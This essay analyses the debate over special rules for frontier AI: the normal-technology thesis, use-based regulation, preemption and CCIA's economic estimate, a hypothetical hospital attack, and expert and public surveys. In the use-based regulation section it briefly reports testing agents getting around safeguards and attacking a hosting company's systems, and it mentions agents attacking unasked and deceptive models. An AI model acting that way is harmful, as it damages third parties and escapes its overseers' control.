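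### How the argument has changed since 2025

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduced the thesis to one claim, that risks and benefits arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They said this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that. It predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that earlier judgements about its limits no longer apply. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 (*What will be left for us to work on?*) that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". His written summary of the talk names self-improvement as one possible cause. This claim is narrower than the one from 2025, although he added that he was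 not losing sleep over the prospect.

Evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Using Anthropic's private data and internal index, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam replies that each further gain needs more money and computing power, and that he sees no acceleration in the field as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists two of their own case studies from August 2026, in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended research.

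A different challenge came from the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted their account of slow economic change but thought that unpredictable new capabilities made AI abnormally dangerous, enough to justify keeping some products off the market. They answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), which sets out three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

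- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It burdens someone other than the person who would cause the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention that shows more of these signs needs a stronger justification. By this test, the state laws on frontier AI are fairly ordinary. They are precautionary and burden developers, but the burdens are small and elected legislatures passed the laws. Blocking a release on unpublished criteria, as the advocacy group ARI accuses the Trump administration of doing, would show all three signs.

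The reply to Thompson also concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption may even make matters worse if criminals take up a new tool in days and hospitals take years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rest their case on the balance between attack and defence. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. But those programs mostly find flaws, whereas PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* describes agents that now attack systems unasked and run fraud schemes from start to finish, so criminals need much less skill.

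Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They accept that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also acknowledge that the American government has been bad at the patient work that resilience requires, and they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, where the two camps agree.

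### Regulating uses instead of development

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of Google Brain, gave the best-known version of this argument in his newsletter *The Batch* in 2024. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng thinks lawmakers should regulate those products rather than the motor, because its manufacturer cannot foresee or control them all. Also in 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that regulators should regulate applications, not technology. In the statement *AI for Startups* (2024), the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Microsoft's leaders asked for rules focused on the application and misuse of AI.

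The argument is persuasive for harms that depend on context. If a bank uses a model to refuse loans, for example, the model's developer could not comply with a rule that made it responsible for every decision.

It works less well when nobody chose the harmful use. The main example in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got around safeguards during testing and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A motor could not do this by itself, and there was no customer or application for a use-based rule to cover. The incident also counts against the claim that risks arise only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that the right remedy was ordinary security practice, such as granting a program only the access it needs. But a law requiring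 that practice would regulate developers while they were still developing a model.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that the law should let innovators experiment without approval unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, and his main example is the early internet. The harm from a mistaken ban is hard to see, because nobody can point to the medicine or company it prevented.

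Thierer's rule works best for harms that people can notice and reverse. Regulators can step in after an online shop mistreats its customers, but they cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model or undo a pandemic. His exception for serious harm also does not define a compelling case, which is what the two sides dispute. Someone who finds the experiments on deceptive models convincing could accept his principle and still want special rules.

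Rules can also help new products spread. Narayanan and Kapoor call the trade-off between regulation and innovation false. Electronic commerce grew partly because a federal law in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, and small drone use rose quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016.

### Competition with China

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said that building, not worrying about safety, would win the future of AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described a race for global dominance. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins."

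If a rival's lead in AI brought a lasting military advantage, even a modest delay could be very damaging, and American rules do not apply to Chinese developers. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause but a much weaker one to a duty to report an incident within 15 days, since reporting takes some staff time but does not stop anyone from training a model.

Being first to build a model is also only part of the competition. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that a country's ability to spread a technology through its economy has a major effect on its power. They add that accidents caused by lax safety rules mostly happen at home, so governments have little reason to compete by loosening those rules. However, they leave out military AI, which worries many supporters of the China argument most. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*,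 a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive strategy.

### Capture, open models and small firms

Large companies may welcome regulation that their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made this case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) with an old economics story about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. He thinks AI safety has both kinds of supporter. Vance also told the Paris summit to ask who would benefit from a safety rule when a big incumbent requests it.

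The argument returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) accepted that the call might be sincere but thought extra time would also benefit the leading developers commercially. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, told PYMNTS that a slowdown would let those developers earn more from existing models and would invite rules against their cheaper open-weight and Chinese competitors.

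A company can profit from a warning that is also true, so motives alone do not settle whether frontier AI is dangerous, but they are a good reason to check who would bear the cost of a particular rule. The revenue test in the three state laws exempts start-ups from most duties, so most of the cost falls on incumbents. Incumbents could much more easily exploit a rule that required every developer to hold a licence. They also disagree with one another. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Indian Express.

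Special rules could still harm small firms indirectly, by discouraging larger ones from releasing weights. Developers cannot control downloaded copies, so requiring them to monitor use or withdraw a model would in effect prohibit open release. Narayanan and Kapoor value open models because outside researchers can study them and defenders can adapt them. Like the 2023 group, they would judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available. That test is sensible for any one release, but it may give a different result for the first open model able to do something dangerous than for the tenth.

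### The cost of many state rulebooks

A company that serves the whole country may have to follow rules from 50 states. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, warned a House subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI. According to Keith, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a December 2026 panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. He expects smaller firms to suffer most and some services to leave certain states.

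The examples are real problems, but few involve frontier AI. Schruers's example concerns child safety. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that a Colorado law would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion, but that law targets algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Other opponents of special rules recommend this kind of use-based regulation. The three state laws on frontier AI are nearly uniform, and a developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's.

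Congress could also reduce the inconsistency among state laws without removing protections, by setting a federal minimum that states may exceed. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a model of this approach, known as floor preemption. It would help consumers more than companies, which would still have to track any state with stricter rules.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

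CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The association lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) observed that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The arithmetic is published, so readers can check how much the figure depends on those assumptions.

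About $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the federal government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. Its own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and it assumes preemption would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying those percentages gives a 3% saving, or $39 billion. This calculation works only if adoption rises by 20 percentage points. If 40% of workers already used AI and that number grew by a fifth, adoption would rise by eight points and the saving would be about $16 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the full saving on to the government.

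The other $561 billion is extra federal tax revenue. CCIA starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It adds up the extra GDP for each year, about $3.24 trillion over the decade, and takes 17.3% of it, the usual share of GDP collected in federal tax. The forecast is for the effect of AI, but CCIA's table credits the whole gain to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if state laws stayed in place.

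CCIA assumes a much smaller effect in its own calculation for contracts. If a 20% increase in adoption raised the economic gain by 20%, the tax figure would fall sharply:

| Assumed effect of preemption | Extra federal tax, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| AI adds nothing to GDP without it (CCIA) | $561 billion |
| It adds 20% to the gain that Penn Wharton forecast | $112 billion |
| Penn Wharton's forecast already includes that 20% | $94 billion |
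| It does not change adoption | $0 |

CCIA calls its estimate conservative because other forecasts of AI's economic effect are several times higher than Penn Wharton's. Those forecasts suggest that the total gain is conservative, but not the share of it that depends on preemption. CCIA gives reasons to expect some effect, such as delayed product launches and higher legal risk, but does not measure them. It also counts no benefit from harm that state laws prevent. In another post, CCIA put the federal benefit at up to $269 billion, less than half as much.

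### One attack on a hospital under two kinds of rules

Suppose a criminal group opens an ordinary account with a frontier developer. The developer's model helps the group find a flaw in the software that a hospital's staff use to log in from home and write code to exploit it. The criminals direct each step. They lock the hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. For four days ambulances have to go elsewhere, and three patients suffer serious injuries because of the delay.

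The use-based rules in this comparison are existing American laws on health data, medical devices and computer crime. The special rules are modelled on California's SB 53.

| When | Use-based rules | Special rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's release | The developer has no duty | The developer publishes a safety framework and a transparency report |
| Before the attack | The hospital assesses its risks, controls access and keeps backups; makers of connected medical devices plan how to fix flaws | The developer follows its own framework |
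| During the attack | The hospital carries out its emergency plan; the criminals are breaking computer-crime law | The developer has to close the account only if its framework commits it to doing so |
| Afterwards | The hospital notifies patients and the federal government of the data breach, within 60 days if it affects 500 or more people | The developer probably has nothing to report |

The developer says nothing in the last row because of the definitions in the state laws. Three injuries fall far short of a "catastrophic risk." Even a much larger attack might not count, because the clause on cyberattacks covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, and here people were in charge.

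Under the use-based rules, the hospital is responsible for its defences whichever AI model the attacker uses, if any. But those rules do not cover the developer, which could have tested the model's hacking ability before release and might have noticed the same account probing 20 hospitals, while each hospital sees only its own network. The rules also provide no money for security staff. Narayanan and Kapoor list hospitals among currently under-defended systems, and they want investment in AI-assisted testing of hospital networks and rewards for experts who report flaws. Without that money, a hospital could break the rules because it cannot afford to follow them.

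Special rules do not stop the attack if the group uses a model downloaded from a small developer or one trained below the compute threshold. They also do not repair the login software.

The result reverses if no criminals are involved and an agent breaks into the hospital by itself while its developer is testing it. Computer-crime law generally requires intent, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge, though the hospital still has to send the notices. SB 53 requires a developer to report to the state any loss of control of a frontier model that injures someone.

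Stricter special rules might have prevented the original attack. If the developer had needed approval before release, a test might have revealed that the model could exploit the flaw, and the regulator could have held the model back while the software's maker wrote a fix. By Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, open models would catch up in a few months, and the hospital would then be safer only if it had installed the fix.

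## Pew's paired surveys of the public and AI experts

Surveys can give a rough idea of how many people who work on AI agree with the 2023 proposal, which had 24 authors, or with "AI as Normal Technology", which had two. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, put many of the same questions to the public and to AI experts in 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, but about as likely to worry that the government would regulate it too little.

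Pew asked about the use of AI in general, so the agreement may not extend to special rules for frontier models.

### How Pew found its experts

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults between August 12 and 18, 2024. They belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so almost every adult has some chance of selection. For this survey, 91% of the panel members Pew approached answered. The response rate is 3% when people who ignored the original letter, declined to join or later dropped out are also counted. Pew can partly correct for those losses by weighting the answers to match the makeup of the adult population, which is known from the census and other large surveys.

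AI experts have no such benchmark, and nobody keeps a list of them, so McClain and colleagues made their own from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included leading technical meetings, such as NeurIPS, and others on ethics, health care, finance or government. The researchers dropped people who lived abroad and found email addresses for 7,933 of the rest. After the first invitations brought few replies, they offered a $25 gift card. Between August 14 and October 31, 2024, 1,013 people completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

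Pew drew its experts from selected conferences, so someone who had given a talk on AI in hospitals qualified, but an engineer at a frontier company who never publishes or speaks in public did not. Two thirds of the experts surveyed worked at a college or university, and 40% were students. Only 21%, or about 210 people, worked for a private company, and Pew did not report how many of them build frontier models.

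Without a benchmark, Pew could not weight the experts' answers, and it cautions that they represent only the people who responded. The sample's gender mix therefore affects the overall results. Men made up 74% of the experts and women 21%, and 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the total would have been about 50% instead of 56%, though the field's actual gender split is unknown because nobody has counted its members.

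### Far apart on outlook, close on regulation

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| It will be negative | 35% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |
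| More concerned that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI's use | 58% | 56% |
| More concerned that it will go too far | 21% | 28% |
| Not sure which concerns them more | 21% | 16% |

The share of experts who fear too little regulation is within two points of the public's, while the shares who fear too much differ by seven points. Pew gives margins of error of ±1.6 points for the public and ±3.1 for the experts, so the margin on a difference between them is √(1.6² + 3.1²), or about 3.5 points. Only the seven-point gap exceeds that margin. Among people who chose a side, most in both groups feared too little regulation, though the share was slightly smaller among experts (67%) than among the public (73%).

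Those margins hold only if the experts who replied resemble those who did not. If experts who feared too little regulation were one and a half times as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be about 46%, not 56%. There is no evidence that this happened, but with an overall response rate of 12%, a moderate difference between the groups could make a minority view look like the majority view.

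The question's wording also limits what the answers can show. Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or that it would not go far enough. The answer depends on both what people want and what they expect the government to do. Someone who wants a licence for every model and someone who favours a few modest rules but expects Congress to pass none would both choose "not far enough".

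Pew ran both surveys before the 2024 election, and expectations may have changed a good deal since then. The Trump administration has opposed many AI rules, so a person whose preferences stayed the same could now have more reason to fear too little regulation.

The parties were closer than one might expect. McClain and colleagues, in the chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, report that 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation, counting people who lean towards each party. (The chapter's text gives the two "not sure" shares the wrong way round. The full results match the table above.)

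### How an optimist can want more regulation

Since 56% of experts were hopeful about AI and 56% were worried about lax regulation, at least 12% must have given both answers. If the two answers were unrelated, about 31% would have given both.

Experts can expect AI to do more good than harm overall and still support regulation, because regulation can target one harm and leave the benefits alone. In Pew's survey, 84% of the experts expected AI to be good for medical care, but 61% expected it to be bad for elections. Seven in ten were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% about biased decisions.

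A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the survey grouped people by the risks and benefits they saw. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Knowing more about a technology may make people more aware of both.

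More than half of Pew's experts (55%) also had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. One expert at a nonprofit wanted only limited regulation so that the country could compete, but said that "for us not to have guardrails around [AI], to me, is wild".

According to McClain and colleagues, 53% of the same experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Among the public, 70% of Republicans lacked confidence, compared with 54% of Democrats. Supporters of light-touch regulation can fairly cite these figures, since someone who worries that there will be too little regulation may still not trust an agency to decide which models go on sale.

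The survey provides less support for special rules for frontier AI. Wrong information, bias and impersonation mostly arise from how models are used, so regulating those uses could address many of these problems. The experts were also less likely than the public to expect AI to cause major harm to humans. Most of the 56% of experts who feared too little regulation were probably worried about something other than the catastrophes that the 2023 proposal was written to prevent.

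### Differences among the experts

Experts' views differed most by employer on whether to trust companies. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. People inside companies may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI.

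University experts were also somewhat less optimistic. McClain and colleagues found that 55% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of experts in private business. With groups of about 670 and 210 people, the margin of error on the difference is nearly eight points, so this gap could be due to chance, though the 21-point gap in trust is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

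Gender mattered more to people's outlook on AI. Among experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and 81% of men and 64% of women expected to benefit personally. The gap was smaller among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Female experts were still more optimistic than men in the general public.

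The report does not give results by gender or employer for the question about too much or too little regulation. Women and academics were more worried, but that does not show that they wanted more regulation, since some optimists also feared lax rules.

### What other surveys of researchers have asked

University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in the same summer as Pew's. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, gave the first results, from 4,260 researchers. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive and kept the survey open from June 20 to July 22, 2024. O’Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which appears to count everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4.3% of the people invited. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter of respondents in the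 United States, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

These researchers were optimistic too. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. When asked to name their biggest worry, about 3% gave an answer the team classed as existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) came up more often.

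That 3% may understate concern about extinction, because a person can be seriously concerned about it and still name misinformation first. Karanam, a member of the team, nevertheless answers the title question of the post *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it put alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, though some of those answers concern much smaller dangers.

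O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because they worry mainly about what people do with it. The answers support this as a description of researchers' worries, but they don't settle whether frontier AI should be regulated differently from other technologies. The 2023 proposal also focused largely on malicious use, yet it placed duties on developers.

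Answers to UCL's policy questions did not consistently support either side. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts, which is hard to reconcile with regulating only uses. Most also wanted "advanced AI models" to be open source, which would make some restrictions on frontier developers unworkable. The survey did not define "advanced" or "open source", so respondents may have had quite different models in mind. Almost everyone thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, a view compatible with nearly any law.

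AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, asks researchers for forecasts instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The group repeated the survey in December 2024 with 1,580 respondents and published the results in September 2026. About a tenth of the people it contacted replied, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Among 1,489 respondents, the median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18%.

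The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, answers of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 55% would produce the same median and mean. In 2023, the median on a similar question was 5%, but that survey worded the question in several ways, so some of the increase may come from wording.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain those researchers are. The first objection is reasonable, since training a model gives researchers no practice in predicting what society will do with it. But even accurate forecasts would not determine what the law should be. One person may think a 5% chance of extinction is enough to justify licensing, while another who puts the chance at 30% may think no national law would help.

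Another survey, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, comes somewhat closer to the question of frontier AI. Of the 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence it surveyed, 77% preferred to prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). This is a view about research priorities rather than government bans.

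The other is more recent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The result concerns frontier AI specifically and suggests much more concern than the UCL figures do. But slowing and stopping are very different policies, and the combined figure does not show how many researchers wanted each. Companies could also agree to slow down without any special rules. As with the other surveys, how far the result applies to the whole field depends on whom the pollsters invited and how many replied.

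The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, almost the same as Pew's 56% two years earlier. Among the panel's members of the public, 42% expected a positive effect, a much higher share than in Pew's survey. This is weak evidence that Americans have become more positive about AI, because the institute recruited these participants separately and had already surveyed many of them about AI. The published results include no question about regulation.

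| Survey | Dates | Closest question to special rules | Did it concern frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues (experts) | August–October 2024 | Whether the government will regulate AI's use too much or too little | No |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Whether "advanced AI models" should be open source | Loosely, and not about legal duties |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | The probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | It concerned future AI, as a forecast |
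| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | None in the published results | It asked when AGI would arrive, not how to regulate it |
| Survey reported by Sandle | Published November 2026 | Whether to slow or stop frontier development | Yes, but about its pace |

The surveys provide decent evidence that many AI researchers want more regulation of some kind, and some evidence that many want frontier development to slow down. None gave researchers a direct choice between special rules and use-based regulation.

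### Who counts as an expert

Each survey defined the field differently. Pew included people who study the business and ethics of AI. AI Impacts drew its sample from what it considered the top AI venues. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected to that selection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, noting that AI ethics has its own leading conferences. Generation Lab's *AI EXPERT SURVEY*, from October 2023, surveyed 216 professors of computer science and engineering. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed researchers who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences and received 524 replies.

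No single definition of "expert" is right, because the debate depends on several kinds of knowledge. A machine-learning researcher may be a good judge of whether tests can find a model's hidden abilities. A security specialist may know more about whether attackers would benefit, and a lawyer or economist may know more about whether a licensing agency would end up serving the companies it licenses. When Pew's experts say that the government will not regulate enough, they are partly speaking outside their field. Their opinion on this deserves some weight, but less than their opinion on how models work.

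The people who know frontier models best are the hardest to survey because they work for a few companies, many of which limit what employees can say, and they have money at stake. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI laboratories and had released 12 of them when SMARTmania described the project. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

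Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a version of AI Impacts' extinction question before an event on the subject. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The surveys also differed in other ways, including their wording and the two years between them, but people who attend an event about extinction are likely to be unusually worried about it.

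Email surveys have a milder form of the same problem. Mitchell ignored an invitation from AI Impacts, as she does most unsolicited requests for work. She suspects that junior people and those keen to be heard are more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits it could look up for everyone it invited, but those traits did not include how worried people were.

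### Open letters and the Statement on Superintelligence

Many people know AI researchers' views from open letters rather than surveys. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Elon Musk. The leading laboratories did not pause, and Musk launched his own frontier developer, xAI, that year.

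Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* asked for much less. Its single sentence called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposed no rules. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top American laboratories. Its brevity made it easier for people with different politics to sign, but also means that readers cannot tell from a signature whether the signer wants licensing, disclosure or no new law.

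In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build such systems safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Other signatories included Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and several former national-security officials. The institute released its own poll of American adults with the statement and opened the statement to public signature. Tens of thousands of people signed.

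The range of names rules out the claim that only a fringe, or only one party, takes the danger seriously. When someone like Hinton signs, readers also learn what a particular person with deep knowledge of the field believes, which they cannot learn from an anonymous survey. When the head of an AI company signs a warning about extinction, they are at least partly admitting something against their own interest, although some sceptics think such warnings make the product look powerful.

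But a list of signatories doesn't show what share of a group agrees, because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and decided not to sign, and there was no way to sign against it. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had posted papers in four areas of AI between January 2020 and February 2024. If 1,000 of them signed a letter, that would show the support of only 0.6% of the group. The real figure could be 5% or 80%, since the other 164,226 include people who agree, people who disagree and people who never heard of the letter.

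A survey with a 12% response rate also lacks answers from most of the people it contacted. But its organisers choose whom to ask before they know the answers, offer more than one answer, and can report how many people did not respond. Organisers of a letter usually start with people they expect to agree. The letter's signature total also mixes AI researchers with actors, clergy and members of the public, whose views matter in a democracy but are not evidence of what researchers think.

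The tension is sharpest in the Statement on Superintelligence, because its test for lifting the ban is a scientific consensus. To apply that test, someone would have to decide whose opinions count, what share of those people must agree, and how to treat those who do not reply. Pew's researchers also had to decide whose opinions to count and how to treat people who did not reply, though their question was much simpler.

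A signature also does not show support for special rules on current models. A person could sign because superintelligence seems uniquely dangerous and still think existing law is adequate for every model on the market. Another could want strict testing of frontier models but refuse to sign because a worldwide ban seems unenforceable or because the same techniques might cure diseases.

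## Polls that ask about the most advanced AI

Most polls of the public ask about "AI", which can mean a spam filter, a chatbot or a self-driving car as well as a frontier model. Two American groups that campaign for tighter rules have asked specifically about the most capable systems. The AI Policy Institute did so in its June 2026 poll, and the Future of Life Institute did so in the poll it released with the Statement on Superintelligence.

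### Standards, bans and proof of safety

Voters in the June poll preferred guardrails to no regulation (78% to 8%) and to a ban (66% to 21%). These guardrails closely fit the definition of special rules because they would require companies to adopt "safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models", including measures to stop AI from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control.

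Few people would vote against preventing biological weapons, so the 78% may partly reflect approval of the goal. The description also covers very different laws, such as a duty to publish a safety plan or a duty to prove that a model cannot help with a weapon.

The AI Policy Institute also asked more specific questions about how to regulate AI. Voters preferred mandatory government review before release to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They also supported a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to run safety tests before release, by 71% to 13%. Mandatory government review would go further than any of the three state laws.

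The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. After reading short explanations of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, 73% of respondents favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many wanted rules "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". Twelve percent opposed strong regulation.

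Most respondents (64%) thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Slightly fewer took these positions on expert-level AI, with 40% wanting developers to wait for such proof and 17% wanting them never to build it. Just 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

These answers concern systems that companies were trying to build in 2025, so they are weak evidence of opinion about the models then on sale. "Slow, heavily regulated" combines two ideas, so respondents who wanted strict rules but no delay, or a delay but no new agency, had to accept both or neither. Neither campaign group told respondents what would count as proof of safety, and if no developer could meet the standard, "not until proven safe" would mean "never".

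### What wording changes

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute compares the answers it got when it asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the lighter option |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
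| Review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government tests for national-security risks | 59% | 23% |

In every case, more respondents favored oversight than opposed it. Support varies by 19 points, partly because the policies differ. It is lowest for testing by government experts, and the critics' argument in that question warned of government influence over private companies. Some respondents may want testing, but not by the government.

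The range might also be wider if different people had answered each question. The institute's report describes split-sample experiments, in which separate groups of respondents see different versions. But the published questionnaire marks only two questions, on past vote and party leaning, as asked of a smaller group, so the same people appear to have answered all eight. People who have just chosen safety review tend to answer consistently when they face a similar choice soon after. They had also read several questions about bioweapons and loss of control before choosing between guardrails and no regulation.

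Two questions about data centres better isolate the effect of the alternative, because the ban was worded the same way in both. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban new data centres from their community, compared with 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

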